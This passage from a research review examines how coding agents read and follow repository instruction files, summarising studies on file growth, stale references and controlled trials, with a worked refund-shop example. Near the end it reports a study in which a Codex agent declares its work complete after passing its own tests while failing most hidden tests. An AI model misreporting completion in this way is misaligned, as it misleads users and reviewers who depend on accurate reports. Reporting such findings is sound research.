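Documentation researchers have concentrated on API references, which list the functions a piece of software offers and how to call them, but agents rarely opened one. Troubleshooting guides came up 11 times and contributor guides once.

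The figures undercount how often instruction files reach the model, because when the harness loads a file automatically, there is no tool call to record. They also exclude code comments and web pages that an agent opens in a browser.

The share for working notes is less certain. Rules based on file names and paths left 54% of the document events unsorted, so Gao and Chen had a language model label most of the remaining paths, and no person checked its labels. The notes clearly exist, since many sit in folders with names like `thoughts/`, but checking the labels could change their share. The sample also included extra sessions from less common agents. After correcting for that, instruction files and working notes together make up about half of all reading and searching instead of 57.4%.

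Agents initiated 62.5% of document consultations themselves, and 9.7% followed a failure. For document use of all kinds, including writing, the self-initiated share was 70.2%. These labels depend on the four events before each consultation. If an instruction file loaded at the start tells the agent to read the architecture notes before editing, and the agent does so ten steps later, the consultation would probably be labeled self-initiated.

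It is unclear whether reading a document leads agents to edit or test code. Agents edited code immediately after only three of 1,328 document reads. They edited code within the next three events after 23.2% of reads, compared with 22.1% at other points in the same sessions. After Gao and Chen adjusted for the stage of the work, the odds of an edit were 1.33 times as high after a read. Tests were clearly less common after reads. They followed within three events 0.5% of the time, compared with 2.2% elsewhere, and adjusting for stage did not remove the difference.

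They found no case of an agent checking its code against a document, but they looked only for a test or build directly after the reading. If an agent read the whole-cents rule and then noticed the missing `round` in its own code, the search would have missed it.

Gao and Chen also examined 33,097 pull requests by agents, of which 41.5% changed a document. In the 4,386 that changed both code and documents over several commits (saved sets of changes), the agent changed code first in 47.3%, documents first in 10.0% and both together in the rest. The agents seem mostly to have updated documents to match the code, rather than using them to plan it. AGENTS.md was among the documents they changed most, in 692 pull requests. An agent can therefore change the instructions that later agents receive, and can add mistakes to them.

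### How programmers use documentation

After a failed test, build or tool call, the first thing agents did was read code in 31.0% of 2,034 cases and read a document in 5.4%. Earlier research summarised by Gao and Chen found that human programmers also rely more on code, and on colleagues, than on documents.

This looks like the opposite of what Koenemann and Robertson observed, since their participants turned to written descriptions mainly when they were stuck. But they could not run the program, so they had few other ways to test an idea. An agent can usually test an idea by running the code.

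Working notes are harder to match with anything programmers do. The closest parallel may be the files that developers in Ko's study left open. Gao and Chen suggest that the notes may serve as working memory for agents with a limited context window, but they can't confirm this from their data.

Programmers may also lose trust in a document more quickly than agents do. One participant in Koenemann and Robertson's study lost trust after a single misleading description, while the agents in Xu and Wu's study mostly kept following outdated instruction files.

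### What instruction files contain

*Agent READMEs* (Chatlatanagulchai, Li and colleagues, 2025) collected 2,303 instruction files from 1,925 repositories where agents had contributed. Two people sorted a sample of 332 files by the kinds of instruction in them, and a third settled disagreements.

| Kind of content | Share of files |
| --- | --- |
| Testing | 75.9% |
| How to write the code, including style | 70.8% |
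| Architecture | 68.1% |
| Development process | 65.1% |
| Building and running the program | 63.0% |
| Overview of the system | 59.0% |
| Security | 14.8% |
| Performance | 14.5% |

Few files covered security, but Chatlatanagulchai and colleagues note that a project may handle it through code review or automated scans instead.

Zarzycki's later survey used language models to split the files into 341,852 statements. The median project had 818 words of instructions. On average, 52.6% of a project's statements were rules, 29.8% were descriptions and 17.6% were references, such as commands and pointers to other files. About half of the projects had a rule about checking the work before declaring it finished. Of the files with rules on commit messages, 7.4% forbade crediting AI for a change and 3.5% required it.

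The models labelled the subjects of statements less reliably than they separated rules from descriptions. Zarzycki labelled 60 statements by hand, and the models matched those labels at most half of the time on broad subject, but more than 80% of the time on whether a statement was a rule or a description.

Most of the rules and other directions (74.0%) came without a reason. A rule alone is often enough. "Round refunds to whole cents" would have prevented the faulty refund patch, but an agent can't tell from it whether store credit has to be in whole cents too.

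Agents write some of these files themselves. Claude Code and Codex each have an `/init` command that drafts one from the repository, and 15.8% of projects had text or headings typical of these drafts. A draft for the refund shop could include the whole-cents rule but not the reason for it. 81.8% of projects had edited their files after creating them.

### Why the files keep growing

These edits mostly add text. In Chatlatanagulchai and colleagues' data, the median change to a Claude Code file added 57 words, while the median number removed was below 15 for every tool. *Why Does CLAUDE.md Keep Growing?* (Chakrabarti, 2026) tracked individual instructions in 1,867 repositories. Over a file's lifetime, the number of instructions grew by an average of 226%, and the median file ended with 39.

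Rewrites that removed at least three quarters of a file at once accounted for 67.2% of the instructions that disappeared. In 52 files that Chakrabarti followed through their first rewrite, the number of instructions grew by 4.8% per commit after it, compared with 2.8% before.

Chakrabarti's explanation is that adding an instruction is easy, but someone who has forgotten why it was added can't tell whether removing it will bring back an old problem. If this is right, instructions should become less likely to be removed as they get older, whereas they should become more likely to be removed if the main reason for removal is that they are out of date.

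It fell, halving about every 3.1 commits. This matters because of how the chances add up. Suppose a project adds four instructions with every commit. If each existing instruction had a constant 10% chance of removal per commit, the file would level off at 40, where the four additions balance four removals:

0.10 × 40 = 4

If an instruction's chance of being removed keeps halving, one that survives its early commits will probably stay for good. Chakrabarti estimates that 74.5% of instructions would never be removed individually. The file would then keep about three of every four new instructions and keep growing until somebody rewrote it.

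The chance of removal could also be falling because people fix bad instructions quickly and keep good ones. Chakrabarti tested a version of this explanation and found that it fitted the data poorly, but the evidence is still only a correlation.

A simulation tested the explanation more directly. Language models maintained a prompt over 51 rounds, with only partial feedback on the hidden requirements it had to meet. The prompts ended up with 211.3% more instructions than the reference version when the models couldn't leave comments, and 1.4% more when they could record why they had added each instruction. The prompts met the same share of requirements in both cases. This shows that losing the reasons for instructions can make a prompt grow, but not that it is the main cause of growth in real projects, where people also edit the files.

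### How often the files go stale

A file that only grows is likely to collect statements that are no longer true. *Codified Context* (2026) describes a project in which outdated documents at least twice led agents to write code that conflicted with recent refactoring. The project's developers added a program that runs at the start of each session and warns the agent when code has changed but the matching document has not.

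Treude and Baltes searched for stale references with a tool made for READMEs. It flags a name that was in the code when the project first added the instruction file but has since disappeared. Of 356 repositories, 23.0% had at least one flagged reference, but these made up only 1.27% of the references checked. When one of the researchers inspected 50 flagged references, 32 were actually stale. The tool also misses names added to the file later. Given both kinds of error, the true number of stale references could be higher or lower.

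Gholinejad found much larger figures in 452 of the most popular repositories on GitHub. In the median file that named any paths, 22% of the paths matched nothing in the repository. A stricter count that excluded bare file names, and folders that projects don't normally store, lowered this to 9.5%.

Treude and Baltes counted only names that had once been in the code, while Gholinejad counted any path that didn't work, including paths to files that the program creates when it runs or that the team has yet to write. If most of the broken paths came from outdated text, documents left unedited through more changes to the project should have had more of them, but they did not. The range of 9.5% to 22% is therefore weak evidence of how many references are out of date.

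Neither check can verify whether a statement about an existing file is true. Both would pass the refund shop's README, because the `legacy` folder still exists.

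## Do instruction files help, and what should they say?

An instruction file takes work to write and keep accurate, so it should benefit the project. Five trials from 2026 compared agents with and without such a file.

*Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) tested four agents on two sets of tasks. The 300 tasks in SWE-bench Lite came from popular Python projects without instruction files, so each agent generated its own. Another 138 tasks came from 12 lesser-known Python projects whose developers had written a file. The agents worked on these tasks with no file, with a generated file and with the developers' file.

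The other trials were narrower. *On the Impact of AGENTS.md Files* (Lulla, Zhang et al., 2026) timed Codex as it recreated small pull requests. *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (Khatri, 2026) compared a file always in the prompt with topic pages the agent could choose to open. *Probe-and-Refine Tuning of Repository Guidance for Coding Agents* (Shepard and Albrecht, 2026) had a model improve a generated file by testing it. *Guardrails Beat Guidance* (Zhang, Wang et al., 2026) tested Claude Code with rules drawn at random from other projects.

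| Trial | Agents | Tasks | Who wrote the file | Solved without and with it | Cost and time with it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gloaguen and colleagues | Claude Code, Codex with two models, Qwen Code | 300, popular projects, one run each | The agent | 48.8%, 48.3% | Cost up 20% |
| The same | The same | 138, lesser-known projects, one run each | The agent | 59.6%, 57.8% | Cost up 23% |
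| The same | The same | The same 138 | Developers | 59.6%, 62.0% | Cost up about 19% |
| Lulla and colleagues | Codex | 124 small pull requests | Developers | Not measured | Median time down 29% |
| Khatri | Claude Code | 15, three runs each | Developers | 53.3%, 55.6% | No clear overall change |
| The same | Codex | 17, three runs each | Developers | 58.8%, 56.9% | No clear change |
| Shepard and Albrecht | A small Qwen model in a research harness | 500, four runs each | A model, refined by testing | 25.5%, 33.0% | 56% more prompt tokens |
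| Zhang and colleagues | Claude Code | 58 selected tasks, one run each | Strangers, chosen at random | 50.0%, 63.8% | Not compared |
| The same | Claude Code | The same 58 | The researchers | 50.0%, 63.8% | Not compared |

The success rates from the study by Gloaguen and colleagues are averages over the four agents. The newest models in the table, such as GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, date from the first half of 2026.

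### Effect on success

Neither generated instruction files nor developers' own files significantly changed agents' success rates in the trial by Gloaguen and colleagues. Developers' files did significantly better than generated ones, by 4.2 percentage points (p = 0.038). With developers' files, Qwen3-Coder's success rate rose from 45.7% to 53.6%, while Claude Code did best with no file. However, most of these differences for individual agents could be due to chance, because with 138 tasks and a success rate near 60%, the standard error of one agent's score is √(0.6 × 0.4 / 138), or about 4 percentage points.

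The agents followed the instruction files. They used uv, a tool for installing Python packages, 1.6 times per task when the file mentioned it and almost never otherwise. Most generated files also contained an overview of the codebase, but these overviews did not help agents reach the right code sooner. GPT-5.1 mini took longer because it searched for the instruction file and reread it, even though the harness had already loaded it.

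Khatri also found no effect on success, whether the agent had the whole file in its prompt or could open topic pages. But the trial had only 17 tasks, too few to rule out an effect. Khatri calculates that it had only a 57% chance of detecting even a 30-point effect, and that detecting a 10-point effect would take 120 to 200 tasks.

Khatri read four nearly passing attempts to find out why they failed. In one, the agent's code was supposed to renew a login token before it expired, but it retried only after a failure. Khatri concludes that the agents lacked skill, not knowledge of the repository. However, four cases is a small sample, and a file describing how the project handles tokens might have helped in the token case.

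The clearest gain came from Shepard and Albrecht. They started from a generated file that contained a summary of the repository and some general advice, and improved it in three to five rounds:

1. The model invents ten bug-fixing tasks for the repository.
2. It attempts each task with the current file, in a single response and without tools.
3. It judges each attempt and proposes changes to the file.
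4. A program applies up to five of the changes and keeps the file under 3,000 characters.

The starting file raised success from 25.5% to 28.3%, and the refined file raised it to 33.0%. A run succeeds if the agent produces a patch that the benchmark can test and that patch passes, so the success rate is the product of two shares:

- no file: 41.7% testable × 61.0% of those passing ≈ 25%
- refined file: 56.2% testable × 58.6% of those passing ≈ 33%

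The whole gain came from the first share. Shepard and Albrecht think the file helped the agent find the right code. They examined 31 tasks that the agent solved consistently only with the refined file. In many of them, the issue named a user-facing feature, but the fix belonged in an internal module. The refund issue is similar because it mentions a discount, which `by_item.py` does not.

However, a patch to the wrong file can still be testable, so the refined file may instead have helped the agent finish. The agent ran out of steps in 14.8% of runs with the refined file and 25.6% without a file. The system then asked the model for a patch in one attempt, which almost never worked. Some of the directions were also wrong. One line for Django named a test in `django/core/tests/`, although Django keeps its tests in a top-level `tests` folder. Shepard and Albrecht did not test a version without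 the file locations, which would have helped separate the two explanations. They also limited the model to about 16,000 tokens of context, far less than current agents have.

In the random-rules trial, the model completed 37 of 58 tasks with random rules, the same number with curated rules, and 29 with none. Zhang and colleagues suggest that any set of instructions puts the model in a more careful mode. No single comparison was statistically significant, so they rely on all seven sets of rules having done better than none. Chance would produce that result once in 128 trials (0.5⁷) if the comparisons were independent, but all seven used the same 58 runs without rules, so unlucky baseline runs would make every set of rules look good. In another experiment on the same tasks, three runs without rules averaged 60.3%, or about 35 tasks, which would reduce the gain to about two.

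The curated rules were also general advice, such as "handle edge cases", so the trial gives no reason to think that random rules could replace facts about a particular project, such as which discount code is live.

### Effect on time and cost

Lulla and colleagues found that Codex took a median of 70 seconds per pull request with an instruction file written by developers, compared with 99 seconds without one. Its median output in tokens fell by 17%, while total token use hardly changed. The researchers checked 50 results to make sure that the agent had made a real attempt, but did not test whether the code worked. The agent could therefore have been faster because it found its way around the codebase sooner or because it checked its work less.

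Gloaguen and colleagues instead found that instruction files raised costs, because agents explored more and ran more tests. The results conflict partly because the studies used different measures. A run can produce less output, and so finish sooner, without using fewer tokens in total. But GPT-5.2 also used 20% more reasoning tokens with developer-written files, which is hard to reconcile with the drop in output that Lulla and colleagues measured on a closely related model. Lulla and colleagues used tasks that changed at most 100 lines in five files, and chose instruction files that covered conventions, structure and the project's purpose. Either choice could have favoured the files.

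One project in Khatri's trial shows how a single fact can save time. The instruction file for opshin, a compiler, warned that the full test suite took more than 20 minutes. With the warning in its prompt, Claude Code ran the full suite 2.4 times per task instead of 3.7 and finished about 24% sooner. Khatri noticed this only after the main analysis, and the finding rests on five tasks.

### Why the trials disagree

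An instruction file adds less when the agent can already find the same information elsewhere. When Gloaguen and colleagues deleted all other documentation from the lesser-known projects, generated files raised success by an average of 2.7% and did better than the developers' files. With the documentation in place, a generated file mostly repeated it. A file adds even less in popular projects such as Django, because a model may have learned about them in training.

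Similarly, it matters who wrote the file, because a developer can add facts from outside the repository, while a generated file contains only what another agent could find in it.

Success rates may also miss the main benefit of such a fact. Yu and colleagues found that many patches pass the tests but break the project's rules. An instruction file that prevented those violations would not change the success rate. In an experiment by Mohammadi and colleagues, as described by Mehtiyev and colleagues, agents chose the better implementation in 100% of decisions when a written standard agreed with the code, 33% when there was no standard, and 0% when the standard called for a worse practice.

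Models also respond differently to the same kind of file. In the trial by Shepard and Albrecht, the general file raised Qwen's success rate by 2.8 points, but Nemotron, another small model, did 3.8 points worse with a general file it wrote itself. With the refined file written for Qwen, Nemotron solved 13.2% of tasks, compared with 28.4% without a file, and often described what it would do instead of doing it. The step limit also mattered. When limited to 50 steps, Qwen did worse with the refined file than with the general one, perhaps because the refined file prescribed a longer procedure.

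Khatri suggests another explanation, that trials may reach different conclusions because they use different agents. A trial can detect an effect only on tasks that its agent sometimes solves and sometimes fails, and those tasks differ between agents. These differences probably add noise, but they can't fully explain the conflict, because Gloaguen and colleagues tested models from three companies and found no significant gain overall.

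### What would block each wrong edit

The trials give a project little reason to write a long instruction file. It would be better to start with the six paths to a wrong edit, and for several of them, changing the code would work better than adding an instruction. He, Wang and colleagues found that agents often break even rules stated in the task. Deleting a dead file prevents an agent from editing it, and an agent will usually see a failing test, since those in Cuadron and Gupta's study nearly always ran tests before submitting their work.

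| Wrong edit | What would block it in the refund shop | Has anyone tested this? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Editing a lookalike | Delete `refunds/simple.py` and `legacy/discount.py`, and correct the README | No; inferred from experiments in which added lookalikes caused failures |
| Changing a function without reading its callers | A checkout test in which four 1,999-cent items with 15% off cost 6,797 cents | No; a list of dependent tests gave unclear results |
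| Writing a new helper where one exists | A pointer to the live `apply_discount` | Partly; a list of functions, with encouragement to reuse them, more than doubled reuse |
| Breaking a rule visible only elsewhere | A sentence that states the rule, and a test whose discount leaves a fraction of a cent | The sentence, yes: it helps, but many violations remain. The test, no |
| Misreading the right code | A clearer name, such as `price_after_discount`, and a test for an exact refund | No; inferred from experiments with misleading names |
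| Following the request too literally | An issue form that asks what the customer paid and what they got back | No |

One test could cover two of these rows. A test that checks for a refund of exactly 1,699 cents on the 1,999-cent item will fail if an agent either forgets to round or mistakes the discounted price for the amount of the discount.

The shop may not be able to delete the `legacy` folder yet, perhaps because accountants still need the old rates. A lint rule, an automatic check on the code, could reject any new import from that folder. This would stop live code from using the old rates, though an agent could still edit the dead file.

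Many rules can't become automatic checks. *TellOnce* (2026), which turns a user's corrections into lasting rules, tried to build checks for 31 such rules. It reports that 19 could not be judged reliably from what the software could observe. Eight of the other 12 became checks that passed every validation case. A project will therefore still need written instructions for some rules, especially those that depend on a reason outside the code.

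### An instruction file for the refund shop

Suppose the shop has deleted its dead code, corrected the README and added the tests. Its AGENTS.md could then be this short:

```
# Working on the shop

- Run the tests with `python -m pytest tests`.
- `config/handlers.json` selects the refund handler. Check it before
  you edit `refunds/`.
- For any discount, call `apply_discount` in `pricing/discount.py`.
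  It returns the price after the discount.
- Round refunds paid through the bank to whole cents, because the bank
  rejects fractions. Round in the refund handler: the checkout also
  uses `apply_discount`.
- If a request leaves out an amount or a deadline, ask. If nobody can
  answer, state in your final reply what you assumed.
```

The file has about 85 words, roughly a tenth of the median length that Zarzycki found. The evidence for its lines varies.

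The evidence for including the **test command** is only that it can reduce effort. In the experiment by Mehtiyev and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 5.5 needed 5.8 tool calls per bug with the correct command and 7.8 without one, and it fixed every bug either way. Claude Haiku 5.5 showed no clear difference in effort. A whole section on testing may not be worthwhile. When Gloaguen and colleagues removed that section from generated files, GPT-5.2's costs fell by 16% on one set of tasks and 21% on the other, with no significant change in success.

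**The settings file (partly tested).** Li and colleagues found that telling agents about an indirect connection can help a great deal, though they tested this only in artificial repositories. The overviews that Gloaguen and colleagues tested mostly described folders, which an agent can list for itself. This line instead describes a connection that no import shows. It names `handlers.json` rather than `by_item.py`, so it stays correct when the shop switches to another handler.

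**The discount function (partly tested).** The experiment by Ma and colleagues supports the pointer, but they listed functions that the agent had written itself. The second sentence, about what the function returns, is an inference. The shop could drop that sentence if it renamed the function `price_after_discount`.

RepoNorm and the experiment by Mohammadi and colleagues both suggest that agents follow a rule more often when it is written down, which supports including the whole-cents rule. Nobody has tested whether adding the reason for a rule improves agents' edits, but it should help with requests that the rule wasn't written for, such as store credit. The sentence about where to round is also an inference. It protects the checkout if an agent doesn't look for the function's other callers.

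**Asking about missing details (inference).** Agents rarely ask for missing information, and it is unclear whether a sentence in an instruction file would change that. The second half of the sentence is for runs that nobody is watching, so that the user at least learns that the agent guessed a detail, such as how many days make a return late.

An instruction file should leave out general advice and formatting rules. Telling a model to handle edge cases gives it no new information, and formatting rules belong in a linter. *Rule Taxonomy and Evolution in AI IDEs* (2026) cites a study that lists overlong files, conflicting instructions and rules that a linter should enforce among the common faults of instruction files.

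A team that keeps seeing unrelated changes in review could reasonably add the general rule "do not refactor unrelated code", though the evidence for it is uncertain. Zhang and colleagues removed each of 18 rules in turn on 35 tasks, and success fell by 20 points without this one. No other rule had a statistically significant effect, but with 18 comparisons at the usual 5% threshold, about one would look significant by chance (18 × 0.05 = 0.9). They also advise telling agents what not to do, because all three rules that seemed to help were prohibitions and all four that seemed to harm were positive instructions. But six of those seven effects were not significant, and the pattern disappears when only changes of more than 10 points are counted, so there is no good reason to rewrite the whole-cents rule as a prohibition.

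### Keeping the file useful

The harness resends the instruction file with the conversation at every step, so a 1,000-token file adds about 50,000 input tokens to a 50-step run, although providers often charge less for repeated text. The extra work the agent does to follow the file can cost more than those tokens. Gloaguen and colleagues found no clear link between a file's length and the cost of a run, and they attribute the extra cost to agents following the instructions.

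A project with more to write down could move details into separate documents and point to them, but the agent may not open them. *Cortex* (2026) cites a test on one coding task in which Claude Code never consulted a store of relevant facts. When the harness inserted the same facts as the agent reached matching file paths, the agent received them in every run. Short rules that prevent serious mistakes are therefore safer in the file the harness always loads. Details about refunds could go in `refunds/AGENTS.md` if the team's harness loads files from subfolders automatically.

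When a collection of rules is very large, software has to choose which ones to show the agent, and it can miss more of the relevant ones as the collection grows. In *TellOnce*, the software selected 93% of the relevant rules when the collection had 47 rules, but only 80% when it had 497. Zhang and colleagues saw no loss of success with up to 50 rules, so a file with a few dozen is probably not too long for the model, though it may be too long for people to keep accurate.

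People can't rely on agents to correct outdated instruction files. In the 732 runs by Mehtiyev and colleagues, no agent corrected the file. Only 21 of the 133 runs that used an outdated path mentioned the mismatch in the final reply, and none suggested fixing the line. This is partly because the task was to fix a bug. Mehtiyev and colleagues recommend checking commands first, since almost every task uses them. Correcting an outdated line is also better than deleting it. Sonnet needed as many calls without the outdated test command as with it, because it had to work out how to run the tests.

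A team could also add a test that checks whether every path in the instruction file exists. This suggestion is an inference. The test would not catch a false statement about a file that exists.

Xu and Wu added a sentence to the user's own instruction file, which applies to every project. It told the agent to give existing code priority over documentation and to list each inconsistency in its final reply. Both agents reported conflicts in all 160 runs with the sentence, neither rewrote existing code to match the outdated line, and every test passed. The sentence works even before anyone has found the outdated line, and the team can use the reports to correct it.

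If a team is changing a convention, the sentence would make agents keep following the old one. The project's file should then describe the change, for example "we are moving from `print` to logging, so use logging in new code". Nobody has tested whether that wording is enough.

Agents can also follow a correct instruction where it doesn't belong. Dhuri (2026), in *Markdown Is Not a Firewall*, gave four agents a one-page rules file and small programming tasks with hidden tests. One rule called for idempotency keys, which let a service recognise a repeated request, and another told the agent to do exactly what the task asked. On these tasks the two rules conflicted. Three agents did what the task asked, and their scores changed by less than 2.5 points. Codex, running GPT-6.1 Sol, added the keys, and the share of hidden tests it passed fell from 99.0% to 67.7%. In 11 of its 36 steps, it passed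 its own tests and reported that the work was complete, although it had failed more than half of the hidden tests.

The 11 steps came from only four repositories, and the hidden tests reflected Dhuri's own view of which rule should win, so another run could turn out differently. But the shop could easily create the same problem. If its file contained only "round all amounts to whole cents", an agent might round each item at checkout and change what customers pay. The words "refunds paid through the bank" limit the rule to the case it was written for.

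To see whether its own file helps, a team can give an agent a few past tasks with and without the file and read the trajectories, since it can't realistically run the 120 to 200 tasks Khatri estimates are needed. For the refund shop, the team would check whether the agent opens `handlers.json` before editing a handler, calls the live `apply_discount`, and rounds anything it shouldn't.
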